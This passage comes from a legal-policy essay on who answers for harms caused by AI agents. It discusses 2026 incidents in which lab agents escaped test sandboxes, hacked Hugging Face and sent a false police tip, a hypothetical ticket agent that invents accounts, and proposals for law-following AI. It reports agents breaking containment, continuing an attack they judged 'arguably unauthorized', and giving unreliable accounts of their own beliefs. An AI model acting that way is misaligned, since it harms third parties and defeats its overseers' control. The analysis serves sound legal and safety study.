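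Disclosure also depends on what a company considers worth disclosing. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had treated earlier agent activity on a wiki as an example of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), not as a security incident to announce. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company has since widened its notices, sending them to 100 outside organisations by 30 September.

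The FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face case (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). The attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to keep its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company three weeks later under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The 17-page subpoena cites no federal law, including the hacking statute, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. California served its own subpoena around the start of October, and two senators sent OpenAI questions, according to TechSpot. Most of this activity concerns OpenAI, but Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified the agencies whose websites its models had misused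 and briefed the White House.

### Why intent is missing

The CFAA covers only intentional access. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack test software on OpenAI's own machines, which they had every right to do. Nobody at the company is known to have intended the agents to access Hugging Face's systems. Even if a court treats an agent as a tool and its operator as the one accessing the system, as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet, a prosecutor still has to prove that the operator intended that access.

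In June 2026 an executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order may lead to more prosecutions of people who send agents to hack for them, but an executive order can't remove the statute's intent requirement.

The false tip raises the same difficulty. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. The form in Philadelphia fits the pretence part of that description well. But the staff who set the task had chosen pages at random, and presumably none of them knew that the form existed or what the model would type into it.

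The closest thing to guilty knowledge is in the agents' written reasoning. As they prepared to attack Hugging Face, one wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. If an employee had written that in an email, it would be the prosecution's best evidence. But the law doesn't treat software as a person, and a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what any human at the company knew.

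What a model writes about its own beliefs may not be good evidence of them either. In July, Anthropic said Claude had carried out the break-ins because it believed its targets were simulated. In its September reassessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and regretted relying on what the model had written about its beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the episode involving the malicious package, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A jury would have little chance of settling what the model "believed" if its developer can't do so with full access to its workings.

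### What Robert Morris intended

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to show how weak security was on the early internet. He had tried to limit how often the program copied itself onto the same machine, but he misjudged the rate, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the program, but the instructions arrived too late to help.

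The CFAA then made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause damage or block their use, with losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so the government didn't have to show that he meant to damage anything. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

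Morris therefore had the intent that OpenAI seems to have lacked. He designed his program to enter computers where he had no account or permission, and it "escaped" only in the sense that it spread faster than he had planned. OpenAI, by contrast, designed its test to keep the agents in. The court also relied on a Senate report explaining that Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" to target people who clearly intend to enter someone else's files, not those who do so by mistake.

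*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) is more willing to cite the case as support for holding AI companies liable, because Morris's program did its damage without further direction from him. That answers the possible defence that a company isn't responsible for anything its software does unattended, but it doesn't establish intent to enter. Neither does the other example it cites, a 2021 civil case in which Porsche sent a software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars. Porsche meant to reach those cars, whatever it thought the update would do to them.

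### Whether a company can be reckless about the means

If nobody at the company intended the break-in, someone may still have been reckless, which in American criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The argument runs like this:

1. A company gives an agent a goal, along with tools that can reach it by lawful or unlawful means.
2. The company knows that agents often reach their goals in ways that nobody intended.
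3. It leaves out safeguards that would have blocked the unlawful means, or doesn't check that they work.
4. Anyone who knowingly takes such a risk without a good enough reason is reckless, even if they didn't choose the particular harm.

OpenAI's published findings support the second and third premises fairly well. The company says agents cheating on their tasks has been a problem for at least a decade. Axios reported that some of OpenAI's models had been rewarded during training after getting answers by unintended methods. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

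The main legal objection is that the CFAA provision Cohen and colleagues rely on requires intentional access. It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is enough only for the damage. A prosecutor who proves that OpenAI was careless about where its agents might go hasn't proved this offence. The argument shows at most that the company's conduct should be a crime, which would be a matter for Congress.

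The fourth premise is also open to dispute, because both companies had taken precautions. OpenAI had isolated its test computers, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their reasons before they remove a safeguard, since a record of careful thought can rebut a charge of recklessness, but the record can also prove that the company knew about the danger. A memo that identifies a risk should help the defence if it explains how the company will contain that risk, but could be the main evidence against the company if it simply approves the test anyway.

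Developers also have a good reason to run the tests, because a developer that never finds out whether its model can hack may release a dangerous one to the public. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and would have had less reason to look if the search could have led to a criminal case. These are strong arguments against prosecuting a company for a first accident that it reports promptly, but much weaker ones for excusing a company that runs the same test again without fixing what went wrong.

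### What a company knows after the first incident

A company that has seen an agent break out once can't plausibly claim it never imagined that could happen. But an incident counts against a company only from the day the company learned of it, and many of the 2026 cases overlapped. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened before it began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The false tip was sent on 18 July. Judging by the dates, several companies seem to have made the same mistake at about the same time, rather than one company ignoring a series of warnings.

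The warnings inside OpenAI are more damaging to it. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests. Within days the agents were reaching the internet again. The company says the people who handled the July incident didn't understand what the earlier team had seen.

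That explanation matters legally because a company's knowledge is scattered among its employees. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's own. Later courts have been reluctant to piece together an intent that no single employee had. A prosecutor could probably show that OpenAI as a whole knew its agents could reach the internet. It would be harder to show that any one person understood the danger and ignored it, unless the staff who let the June test continue knew more than OpenAI has disclosed.

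Large numbers complicate the question further. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. If each run carries a probability *p* of a break-in, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one break-in is about 4% in a thousand runs and 99% in a hundred thousand. The second figure is probably too high, because four of the six runs attacked the same company through the same coincidence of names and so weren't independent. Still, a laboratory that knew the rate and kept testing on that scale without fixing the fault could be nearly certain of another break-in.

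Criminal law often treats near-certainty about a result as knowledge, but is less ready to do so when the certainty is only statistical. The builder of a long bridge can be almost sure that some worker will be injured, but nobody says the builder knowingly injured that worker. A robotaxi company can be just as sure that one of its cars will break a traffic law this week. These cases usually aren't crimes because the activity is worthwhile and the company takes reasonable care. Repeated incidents therefore matter mainly because they change what counts as reasonable care. Leaving an agent's internet connection unchecked is much harder to defend after July 2026 than it was in January.

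Fixing the fault lowers the risk but may not remove it. Anthropic simulated the exercise that had led to the malicious package. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to the real world. Even so, given these results, it could not call a similar break-in unforeseeable if it ran one of these models with the same safeguards off and the internet connected.

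A company that avoids such knowledge by not looking may still be treated as having it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company could meet that test by switching off a monitor because of what it might find, but not merely by failing to run one.

### Why a robotaxi's error is easier to deal with

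The California DMV and NHTSA could both act against Waymo without attributing intent to its software or engineers. The DMV could ban the cars from the state's freeways only if it found a hazard, but it didn't have to show that anyone at the company wanted them to enter construction zones. NHTSA could likewise treat the school-bus violations as a defect.

Traffic law can do without intent because the penalties for ordinary violations are small, but hacking can bring years in prison. Simply dropping the intent requirement from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would be a mistake, because someone whose laptop caught a virus and started attacking other computers would be a criminal, despite being one of the victims.

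When the state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop its tests, they wanted a remedy closer to the DMV's. But OpenAI held no permit from them that they could restrict, and they would have needed a court order to enforce the request. The companies restricted themselves instead. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review, and in October it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Waymo needs the DMV's agreement to return to California's freeways, while OpenAI and Anthropic can largely decide for themselves when their tests are safe to resume.

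## How responsibility can be divided among user, deployer and developer

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is hard to find anyone who intended an offence. Users will more often ask an agent for something it can get only by breaking a rule. Suppose a man wants to take eleven friends to a concert with a limit of four tickets per customer. He tells his AI agent that he knows about the limit and wants twelve anyway. The agent buys four through his account, opens two more accounts in invented names and buys four through each. One company, the deployer, sells him the agent, and another, the developer, built the model it runs on.

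### What ticket law forbids

The U.S. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, makes it unlawful for "any person" to circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits. The ban doesn't mention intent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act alongside the states, explains that it covers buying tickets under fake identities. The man's two invented customers fit that description.

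To collect a civil penalty, the FTC must show that the buyer knew of the violation or that the circumstances fairly implied it. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). If each of the two extra purchases counted as one violation, the man could owe up to $106,176.

The real cases are much bigger. The FTC accused the ticket broker Elite Events of using hundreds of hired buyers, many of them abroad, to get around ticket limits for more than 2,400 events. The broker and its two owners accepted a penalty of more than $10.7 million in 2026, but they will pay only $300,000 unless they are found to have lied about their finances. In October the Justice Department sued another broker, REPS, and three of its executives, accusing them of buying 18.5 million tickets for resale (Alston (2026), in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert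 Tickets for Resale Purposes*).

A third broker, Key Investment Group, argued that the Act applies only to people who use bots. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026) because the Act covers "any person" and never uses the word "bot". The judge also thought it didn't matter how strictly the ticket seller enforces its limits. He ruled only that the case could continue, and a constitutional challenge was still pending in May, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

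Key overstated the problem in telling Meadowlands Media that, on the FTC's reading, anyone who "uses more than one account" could be breaking federal law. The FTC accuses Key of using thousands of fictitious names, whereas a couple who each buy through a real account deceive nobody. But Key's objection does apply to the man with twelve tickets, who could be in violation even though he is not a broker.

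### The agent as an instrument

Someone who uses another person as an unwitting instrument is directly liable for the result. If a smuggler hides drugs in a courier's suitcase, the law can treat the smuggler as the one who carried them, and the courier as an "innocent agent". The prosecutor has to prove that the smuggler brought about the act and had the mental element the offence requires. The smuggler can be convicted even though the courier has no guilty mind, so software's lack of a mind shouldn't prevent the conviction of someone who uses it in the same way.

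This is the simplest way to hold the man responsible. He knew the limit, asked the agent to exceed it and got what he wanted. He didn't choose the invented names, but he never suggested the obvious lawful way to get twelve tickets, which was for his friends to buy some themselves.

The deployer may be directly liable too. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case, the deployer could be the one that opened the accounts if the agent's browser ran on its servers. The Maryland judge mentioned "humans who write the code" as possible causes of the harm that Congress wanted to stop, although his case was against brokers, not programmers.

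A user's direct liability is much harder to establish when the user asks for something lawful and the agent picks unlawful means. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches a team of other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Copyright law doesn't require intent, but it requires a voluntary act of copying, and the user's request is probably too general to count as one.

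### Who would be the agent's employer

A claimant can hold an employer vicariously liable by proving only that an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer had forbidden it. If the man had employed a personal assistant who defrauded the ticket seller to get him his tickets, he might have to pay even though he never mentioned the limit.

An AI agent doesn't fit this rule well. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control, and software can't agree to anything. It also can't commit a legal wrong, so strictly speaking there is nothing for the employer to answer for. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has authority to spend $100 but spends $150, and who may have to pay the extra $50. Software can't pay, so the user and the deployer have to settle who bears the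 loss.

It is also unclear whether the user or the deployer would be the employer. The user gives the orders, but the deployer configures the agent and can replace it. Courts tend to treat a worker as an employee if the employer controls how the work is done, and as an independent contractor if the customer only specifies the result. If a plumber carelessly floods the flat below, the plumbing firm is normally liable, not the householder who hired it. A user who asks for tickets and leaves the rest to the agent looks much more like the householder than the firm. If courts accepted that comparison, vicarious liability would fall on the deployer.

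Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that, whatever the software's legal status, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Contract law already takes roughly this approach, since electronic agents can form a contract that no human has read.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a more graduated rule in Roman law for slaves, who were also not legal persons. A master who had ordered a deal was liable for all of it, while one who had only given the slave a fund to manage was liable up to the fund's value. Under a similar rule, the man would be fully liable if he told his agent to beat the limit, but for anything it did unasked he would owe no more than the money he had entrusted to it. That would make an ordinary user's risk predictable, but a victim whose loss exceeded that amount would have to recover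 the rest from one of the companies or bear it.

### What reasonable care would require

A negligence claim can be brought against the user, the deployer and the developer. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and caused foreseeable harm. Ayres and Balkin, writing about chatbots that defame people, propose that the duty should depend on each party's role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for problems and keep updating the system. Users would have to take care over what they ask for and how they use the answer.

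A careful deployer would probably make its agent ask before opening an account in a new name. The check is little trouble, so leaving it out looks careless. Finding someone who could sue is harder. American courts seldom award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage. Disappointed fans would also have little loss to prove. If 40,000 people missed out on the concert, each lost a 1-in-5,000 chance of a seat to the eight extra tickets. The difficulty of finding a plaintiff is a good reason to leave enforcement to the FTC and the states.

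Developers may argue that they could not have foreseen exactly how an agent would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article about agents that injure people, objects that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. That seems right, because liability for negligence generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it.

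A deployer can't easily claim now that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its owner's wishes, because there is good evidence about the kinds of harm to expect. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that could send email and run commands on their own virtual machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and the setup was full of bugs, so the study doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

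### Defective software

Product liability applies to the developer and deployer, not the user. In the United States, the claimant has to show that a defective product caused an injury or damaged property. If the claim is about the product's design, courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. A standard American definition limits products to "tangible personal property", so an AI agent may not count as a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed.

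The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies through national laws to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

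Under the directive, the deployer can be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the victim can claim the whole amount from either. While a company controls the product, it remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply a necessary safety update. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

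However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. If a defective agent wiped a European user's family photographs while opening accounts, the user could claim for them, but a ticket seller could not claim for the cost of cancelling false accounts, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

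### Helping someone else break the law

A person who helps or encourages an offence can be as guilty as the one who commits it. The prosecutor has to prove that somebody committed the offence, that the accused helped or encouraged it, and that the accused meant to do so. A little encouragement can be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites a 1997 English case in which the court said that a husband would have encouraged his wife's murder by answering "oh goody" to the man who proposed it.

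A Replika chatbot gave Jaswant Singh Chail plenty of encouragement to assassinate the Queen. When he told it in December 2021 that he believed this was his purpose, it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. A human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the software could not have the necessary intent. The judge did not focus on whether Replika was liable.

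A company that offers the same service to everyone seldom intends to help with any particular offence. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing platforms that the terrorist group used like anyone else.

The deployer helped the man get his tickets, but the BOTS Act is a civil law with no general rule on helpers. Besides the buyer, it covers only people who sell the tickets, and they are liable if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The man would therefore violate the Act a second time if he resold his tickets. The deployer sells no tickets, so the rule on sellers would not apply to it, however much control it had over the agent.

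### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might answer any of these claims by arguing that the agent acted by itself. California removed that defence from 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the sponsor of AB 316, the bill that created the section, was thinking of cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

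Suppose the ticket seller sues the deployer in California for the cost of dealing with the false accounts. The deployer can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to open them. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this, or that its product did not cause the loss. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the California law also allows it to present evidence of other parties' comparative fault.

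The forbidden defence may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. An agent's autonomy is often the reason its conduct was hard to foresee, so a company can use much of the same evidence to argue that the conduct wasn't foreseeable. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition's main effect may be on how a jury divides responsibility. Jurors can split it between the companies and the user, as the Benavides jury split it between Tesla and the driver, but presumably they can't assign 30% to the agent and leave that share unpaid.

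The section creates no new claim. The ticket seller still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and if the law doesn't compensate its kind of loss, the deployer wins without having to raise the system's autonomy. The section also doesn't help a prosecutor, because it applies only to lawsuits over harm to a plaintiff.

### Changing the facts

The case against each party depends on what that party said and knew. These are rough judgements of how strong a case the FTC or the ticket seller would have under current American law.

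| Facts | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knew the limit and asked for twelve anyway | Strong | Moderate, if its servers opened the accounts | Weak |
| He said only "get me twelve" | Weak, unless he found out | Moderate | Weak |
| He knew the limit, and the developer had advertised the ability | Strong | Moderate | Moderate to strong |
| He knew the limit, and the deployer had been warned | Strong | Strong, if its servers opened the accounts | Weak |

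If the man had bought the tickets himself, he would have seen the limit on the seller's page. When an agent visits the page for him, a man who says only "get me twelve" may never learn about it. The FTC might still obtain an order against him, but a penalty would depend on whether the circumstances implied that he knew. The agent's records would be important evidence. If it asked him to approve two new accounts and he tapped "yes", he would find it hard to claim he didn't know. If eight of the tickets arrived in the names of people he had never heard of, he at least had reason to ask questions before using them. Without evidence like this, the deployer looks more responsible than the man, because it decided how its agent would respond to a limit.

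Advertising the model as a way around ticket limits would hurt the developer's case most. Normally the developer could argue that its model has many lawful uses, a defence that the Supreme Court accepted for video recorders in Sony v. Universal (1984). But in MGM v. Grokster (2005) the court held that companies could be liable for their users' copyright infringement if they had promoted it. A court might not extend these copyright cases to tickets, but a slogan such as "never worry about ticket limits again" would still be good evidence that the developer wanted its customers to get around the limits. The slogan would not excuse a user who knew about the limit, though it might justify a smaller penalty if it had convinced him that getting around it was legal.

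A warning limits what the deployer can claim not to have known. The FTC argued this against Key, alleging that ticket vendors had warned the broker about complying with the Act. A case against Ticketmaster may show how specific such a warning has to be. The FTC and seven states accuse the company of ignoring brokers' violations so it could collect $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024, according to Reuters' Godoy (2026).

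Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company, argued in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the complaint did not adequately allege that Ticketmaster knew or should have known about any particular illegal ticket. Houghton (2026) reported in September that the judge had refused to dismiss the case (*Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation has since called the lawsuit a "perversion" of the Bots Act (Houghton (2026), *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

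The objection would be less convincing if it came from the deployer of a ticket-buying agent. Ticketmaster has to work out which of its many sellers are cheating, but a deployer could stop its own agent from opening accounts in invented names without knowing about any particular ticket.

### Proposals for reaching the people behind the agent

Several legal scholars have concluded that AI agents don't need to become legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal status only through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Scholars disagree more about how to assign responsibility for an agent's conduct to a human.

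Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, because it has no human-like intentions to look for. They would judge the people behind it by whether they acted reasonably. They argue that the law asks what a human defendant meant mainly to protect liberty, which software does not have. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a man accused of making threats had some understanding of how threatening they were, because people might otherwise censor themselves.

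The makers and users of an autonomous system do have intentions, however. Ayres and Balkin insist that humans are always the real parties, so a rule that presumes intent from the system's conduct could punish a person who never had that intent. This is acceptable if the person has to pay damages, but not if they are sent to prison.

Mukherjee and Chang would examine the agent more closely. They treat its pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. They then map how each person, company and system contributed to the harm. In the ticket case, a court might find that the agent ran into the limit, predicted that new accounts would get around it, and opened them without needing approval. The missing approval step is good evidence about the deployer, which chose to leave it out. The prediction is weaker evidence, because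 nobody may have read it before the lawsuit. The court would therefore rely mostly on the safeguards, which it can already consider in an ordinary negligence case.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh a set of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. This approach is more flexible than a general presumption, but its results would be harder for a company to predict.

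Krook is interested in agents that hire people. An agent with a payment card can already do this through gig-work sites. In February 2026, an agent advertised on one such site, RentAHuman, for someone to hand its owner a cold Pepsi at the door of Soho House in Barcelona. An agent could also hire two strangers to buy four concert tickets each through their own accounts. Nobody would need a false name, and neither stranger would exceed the ticket limit. The FTC might still call this circumvention, since Elite Events used hired buyers and Key allegedly bought hundreds of accounts from strangers. The two buyers could reasonably say they thought they were running an errand.

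Krook would make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Krook would also create intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability is easier to defend for a developer, which can improve the model and buy insurance, than for someone who earns $10 by buying tickets for a stranger. Ayres and Balkin's test of reasonable conduct seems fairer to that worker, and would still hold liable anyone who ignored obvious signs of fraud. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing agents to obey the law.

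### Control or benefit

Assigning liability to whoever has control works well for robotaxis, because one company controls nearly everything. In the concert ticket case, the man controls the request, the deployer controls whether the agent can open accounts without asking, and the developer influences how readily the model looks for a way around an obstacle. Any of them might have prevented the purchase, so control alone isn't enough to decide who should answer for it.

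A simple control test would also reward companies for giving up control. A deployer that is liable because its servers opened the accounts could move the browser to the customer's computer. A developer could publish its model for anyone to download and run. Some of the agents Shapira and colleagues tested used such a model, Kimi K2.5, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. A better test would base liability on how much control a company could reasonably have kept, so that it could not escape liability by removing an approval step.

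The rival principle is that whoever benefits from an activity should pay for the harm it causes, which is one traditional justification for making employers pay for their employees' mistakes. Suppose the man could resell his eight extra tickets for $200 each above what he paid, while the deployer earns a $2 commission and the developer earns 10 cents for the use of its model. The man would receive $1,600 of the $1,602.10 total gain. If a court divided a penalty in proportion to these gains, the deployer would pay about 0.1% of it, even though it could prevent the same violation by all its customers with a single change to its agent.

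Benefit also can't determine who is responsible when nobody gains. It is hard to see what Anthropic, or anyone else, gained from the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company can also profit from violations it is honestly trying to stop. Ticketmaster earns a fee when a broker resells a ticket on its platform, whether or not it knows how the broker got the ticket. The alleged $3.7 billion in fees matters mostly as a possible motive for ignoring violations.

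Who benefits from an agent's action can still show whom it was really working for. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. If an agent broke a ticket limit because of a deal like that, the deployer would look much more like its principal than the user would.

Control is a better guide than benefit to who should answer, though each party's responsibility should be limited by what it knew or should have known. Benefit is more useful for deciding how much a responsible party should pay. REPS allegedly made nearly $121 million by reselling tickets, so a $300,000 penalty, the amount Elite Events will pay, would leave it with more than 99% of that money.

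## Whether the agent should refuse an unlawful request

If the man's agent had refused to open accounts in invented names, he would have had to ask his friends to buy some of the tickets, and nobody would have needed to divide the blame between him and two companies. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse such requests, at least where the stakes are high. Their "law-following AI" would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second rule would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered.

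### The argument for refusal

The proposal has five premises:

1. Agents can do much of what a person can do at a computer, including things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them.
2. An agent that is merely loyal will break the law when this helps its user.
3. Punishing people afterwards will miss many violations.
4. AI models can read laws and reason about them, so the law can impose duties on agents without making them legal persons.
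5. People design agents, and can design them to carry out those duties.

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings to obey it, and in some of those settings should require proof that they do so before deployment.

The break-ins of 2026 leave little doubt about the first premise. On the second, O'Keefe and colleagues describe "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their user. A henchman weighs the gain against the chance of a penalty, as a robotaxi company can with parking fines. The man with twelve tickets could owe up to $106,176, but if the authorities penalise only one such fan in 100,000, the expected penalty is about a dollar. A henchman would therefore buy the tickets, while a law-following agent would ignore the odds of getting caught.

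The third premise is more convincing for some users than for others. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, and they disagreed about private companies, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Some thought that rules like those for employers would give companies enough reason to control their agents. Others pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that insurance against hacking doesn't seem to have made companies much more secure.

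Few participants disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human staff. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon crimes committed on his behalf. Human officials may still refuse an order because they fear prison or have a conscience, but an AI agent does not face prison. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a team of government AI agents hacks a political candidate's self-driving bus and steers it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. They think the argument for refusal is strongest in government and are unsure how far it extends elsewhere.

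Robotaxis are a precedent for checking agents before deployment, since California requires a company to certify that its cars can obey traffic law before it gets a permit. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that governments verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power. But a company's assurance is a poor substitute for testing, since Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses even though the company had certified them.

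### Duties without personhood

A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. Children, for example, have rights and relatively few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily any rights. The law would have to treat some actions as the agent's own and impose duties that those actions could breach. Slavery is the obvious historical case of duties without rights, and they mention it only to reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a less troubling parallel in Spain, where some entities have duties without being full legal persons.

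Texas treats the software in a self-driving car as the operator but sends any ticket to a company or owner. The software needs no rights of its own, because the company can contest the ticket.

Some workshop participants objected that it would be unfair to judge whether an agent had broken its duties without giving it rights such as legal counsel and an appeal. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some rights would probably be necessary. That seems true if a court would punish the agent itself, but much less so if only a company could lose anything.

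Other participants worried that giving agents duties would distract attention from their developers. The proposal leaves existing liability rules unchanged, which is a fair answer in principle. But California has already had to bar defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, and a company would find that argument easier to make if the agent had broken a legal duty of its own.

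For self-driving cars, Britain avoids the problem by judging the car's conduct as if an individual had been in control, and then dealing with the company. A developer could similarly train an agent to check, before it acts, whether a person doing the same thing would break the law. An agent can therefore follow the law without being a legal actor, so the argument depends less on the premise about legal duties than on the premise about design.

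### Unclear and conflicting laws

Laws are often vague, which makes the proposal harder to carry out. Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which would have made the proposal nearly hopeless. AI models can now read the law as written. On LegalBench, a 2023 test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, though models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had earned several A+ grades on law school exams.

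Knowing the law well doesn't help an agent much when judges disagree about it, as they did over Perplexity's shopping agent. An agent that tried to predict court rulings might have refused to shop on Amazon in the spring of 2026 and agreed to do so in the autumn.

O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. One way to decide how much is to compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose that the agent thinks an action is unlawful with probability *p*, that the action would do harm *H* to other people if it is, and that refusing would cost the user a benefit *B* if it isn't. The agent should refuse when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

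*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the possible harm is 99 times the benefit, the agent should refuse once the chance of illegality is above 1%, but if the harm is only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold rises to 80%. An agent acting as the user's henchman would instead weigh the benefit against the user's likely penalty, not the harm to others.

Whether a request is lawful can depend on where the developer and the user are, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the company's first published rules for its models. An online bet that is lawful in Britain may be illegal in Utah, and the agent may not know where its user is. Sometimes one country requires what another forbids, such as handing over a customer's records. The agent then has no lawful option and can only stop and ask a human to decide.

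O'Keefe and colleagues reply that morality is even vaguer than the law, and that courts can at least settle disagreements about the law. That is a good reason to prefer the law to a developer's own moral code, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to decide in seconds, since a court may take months.

### Safe, justified and trivial lawbreaking

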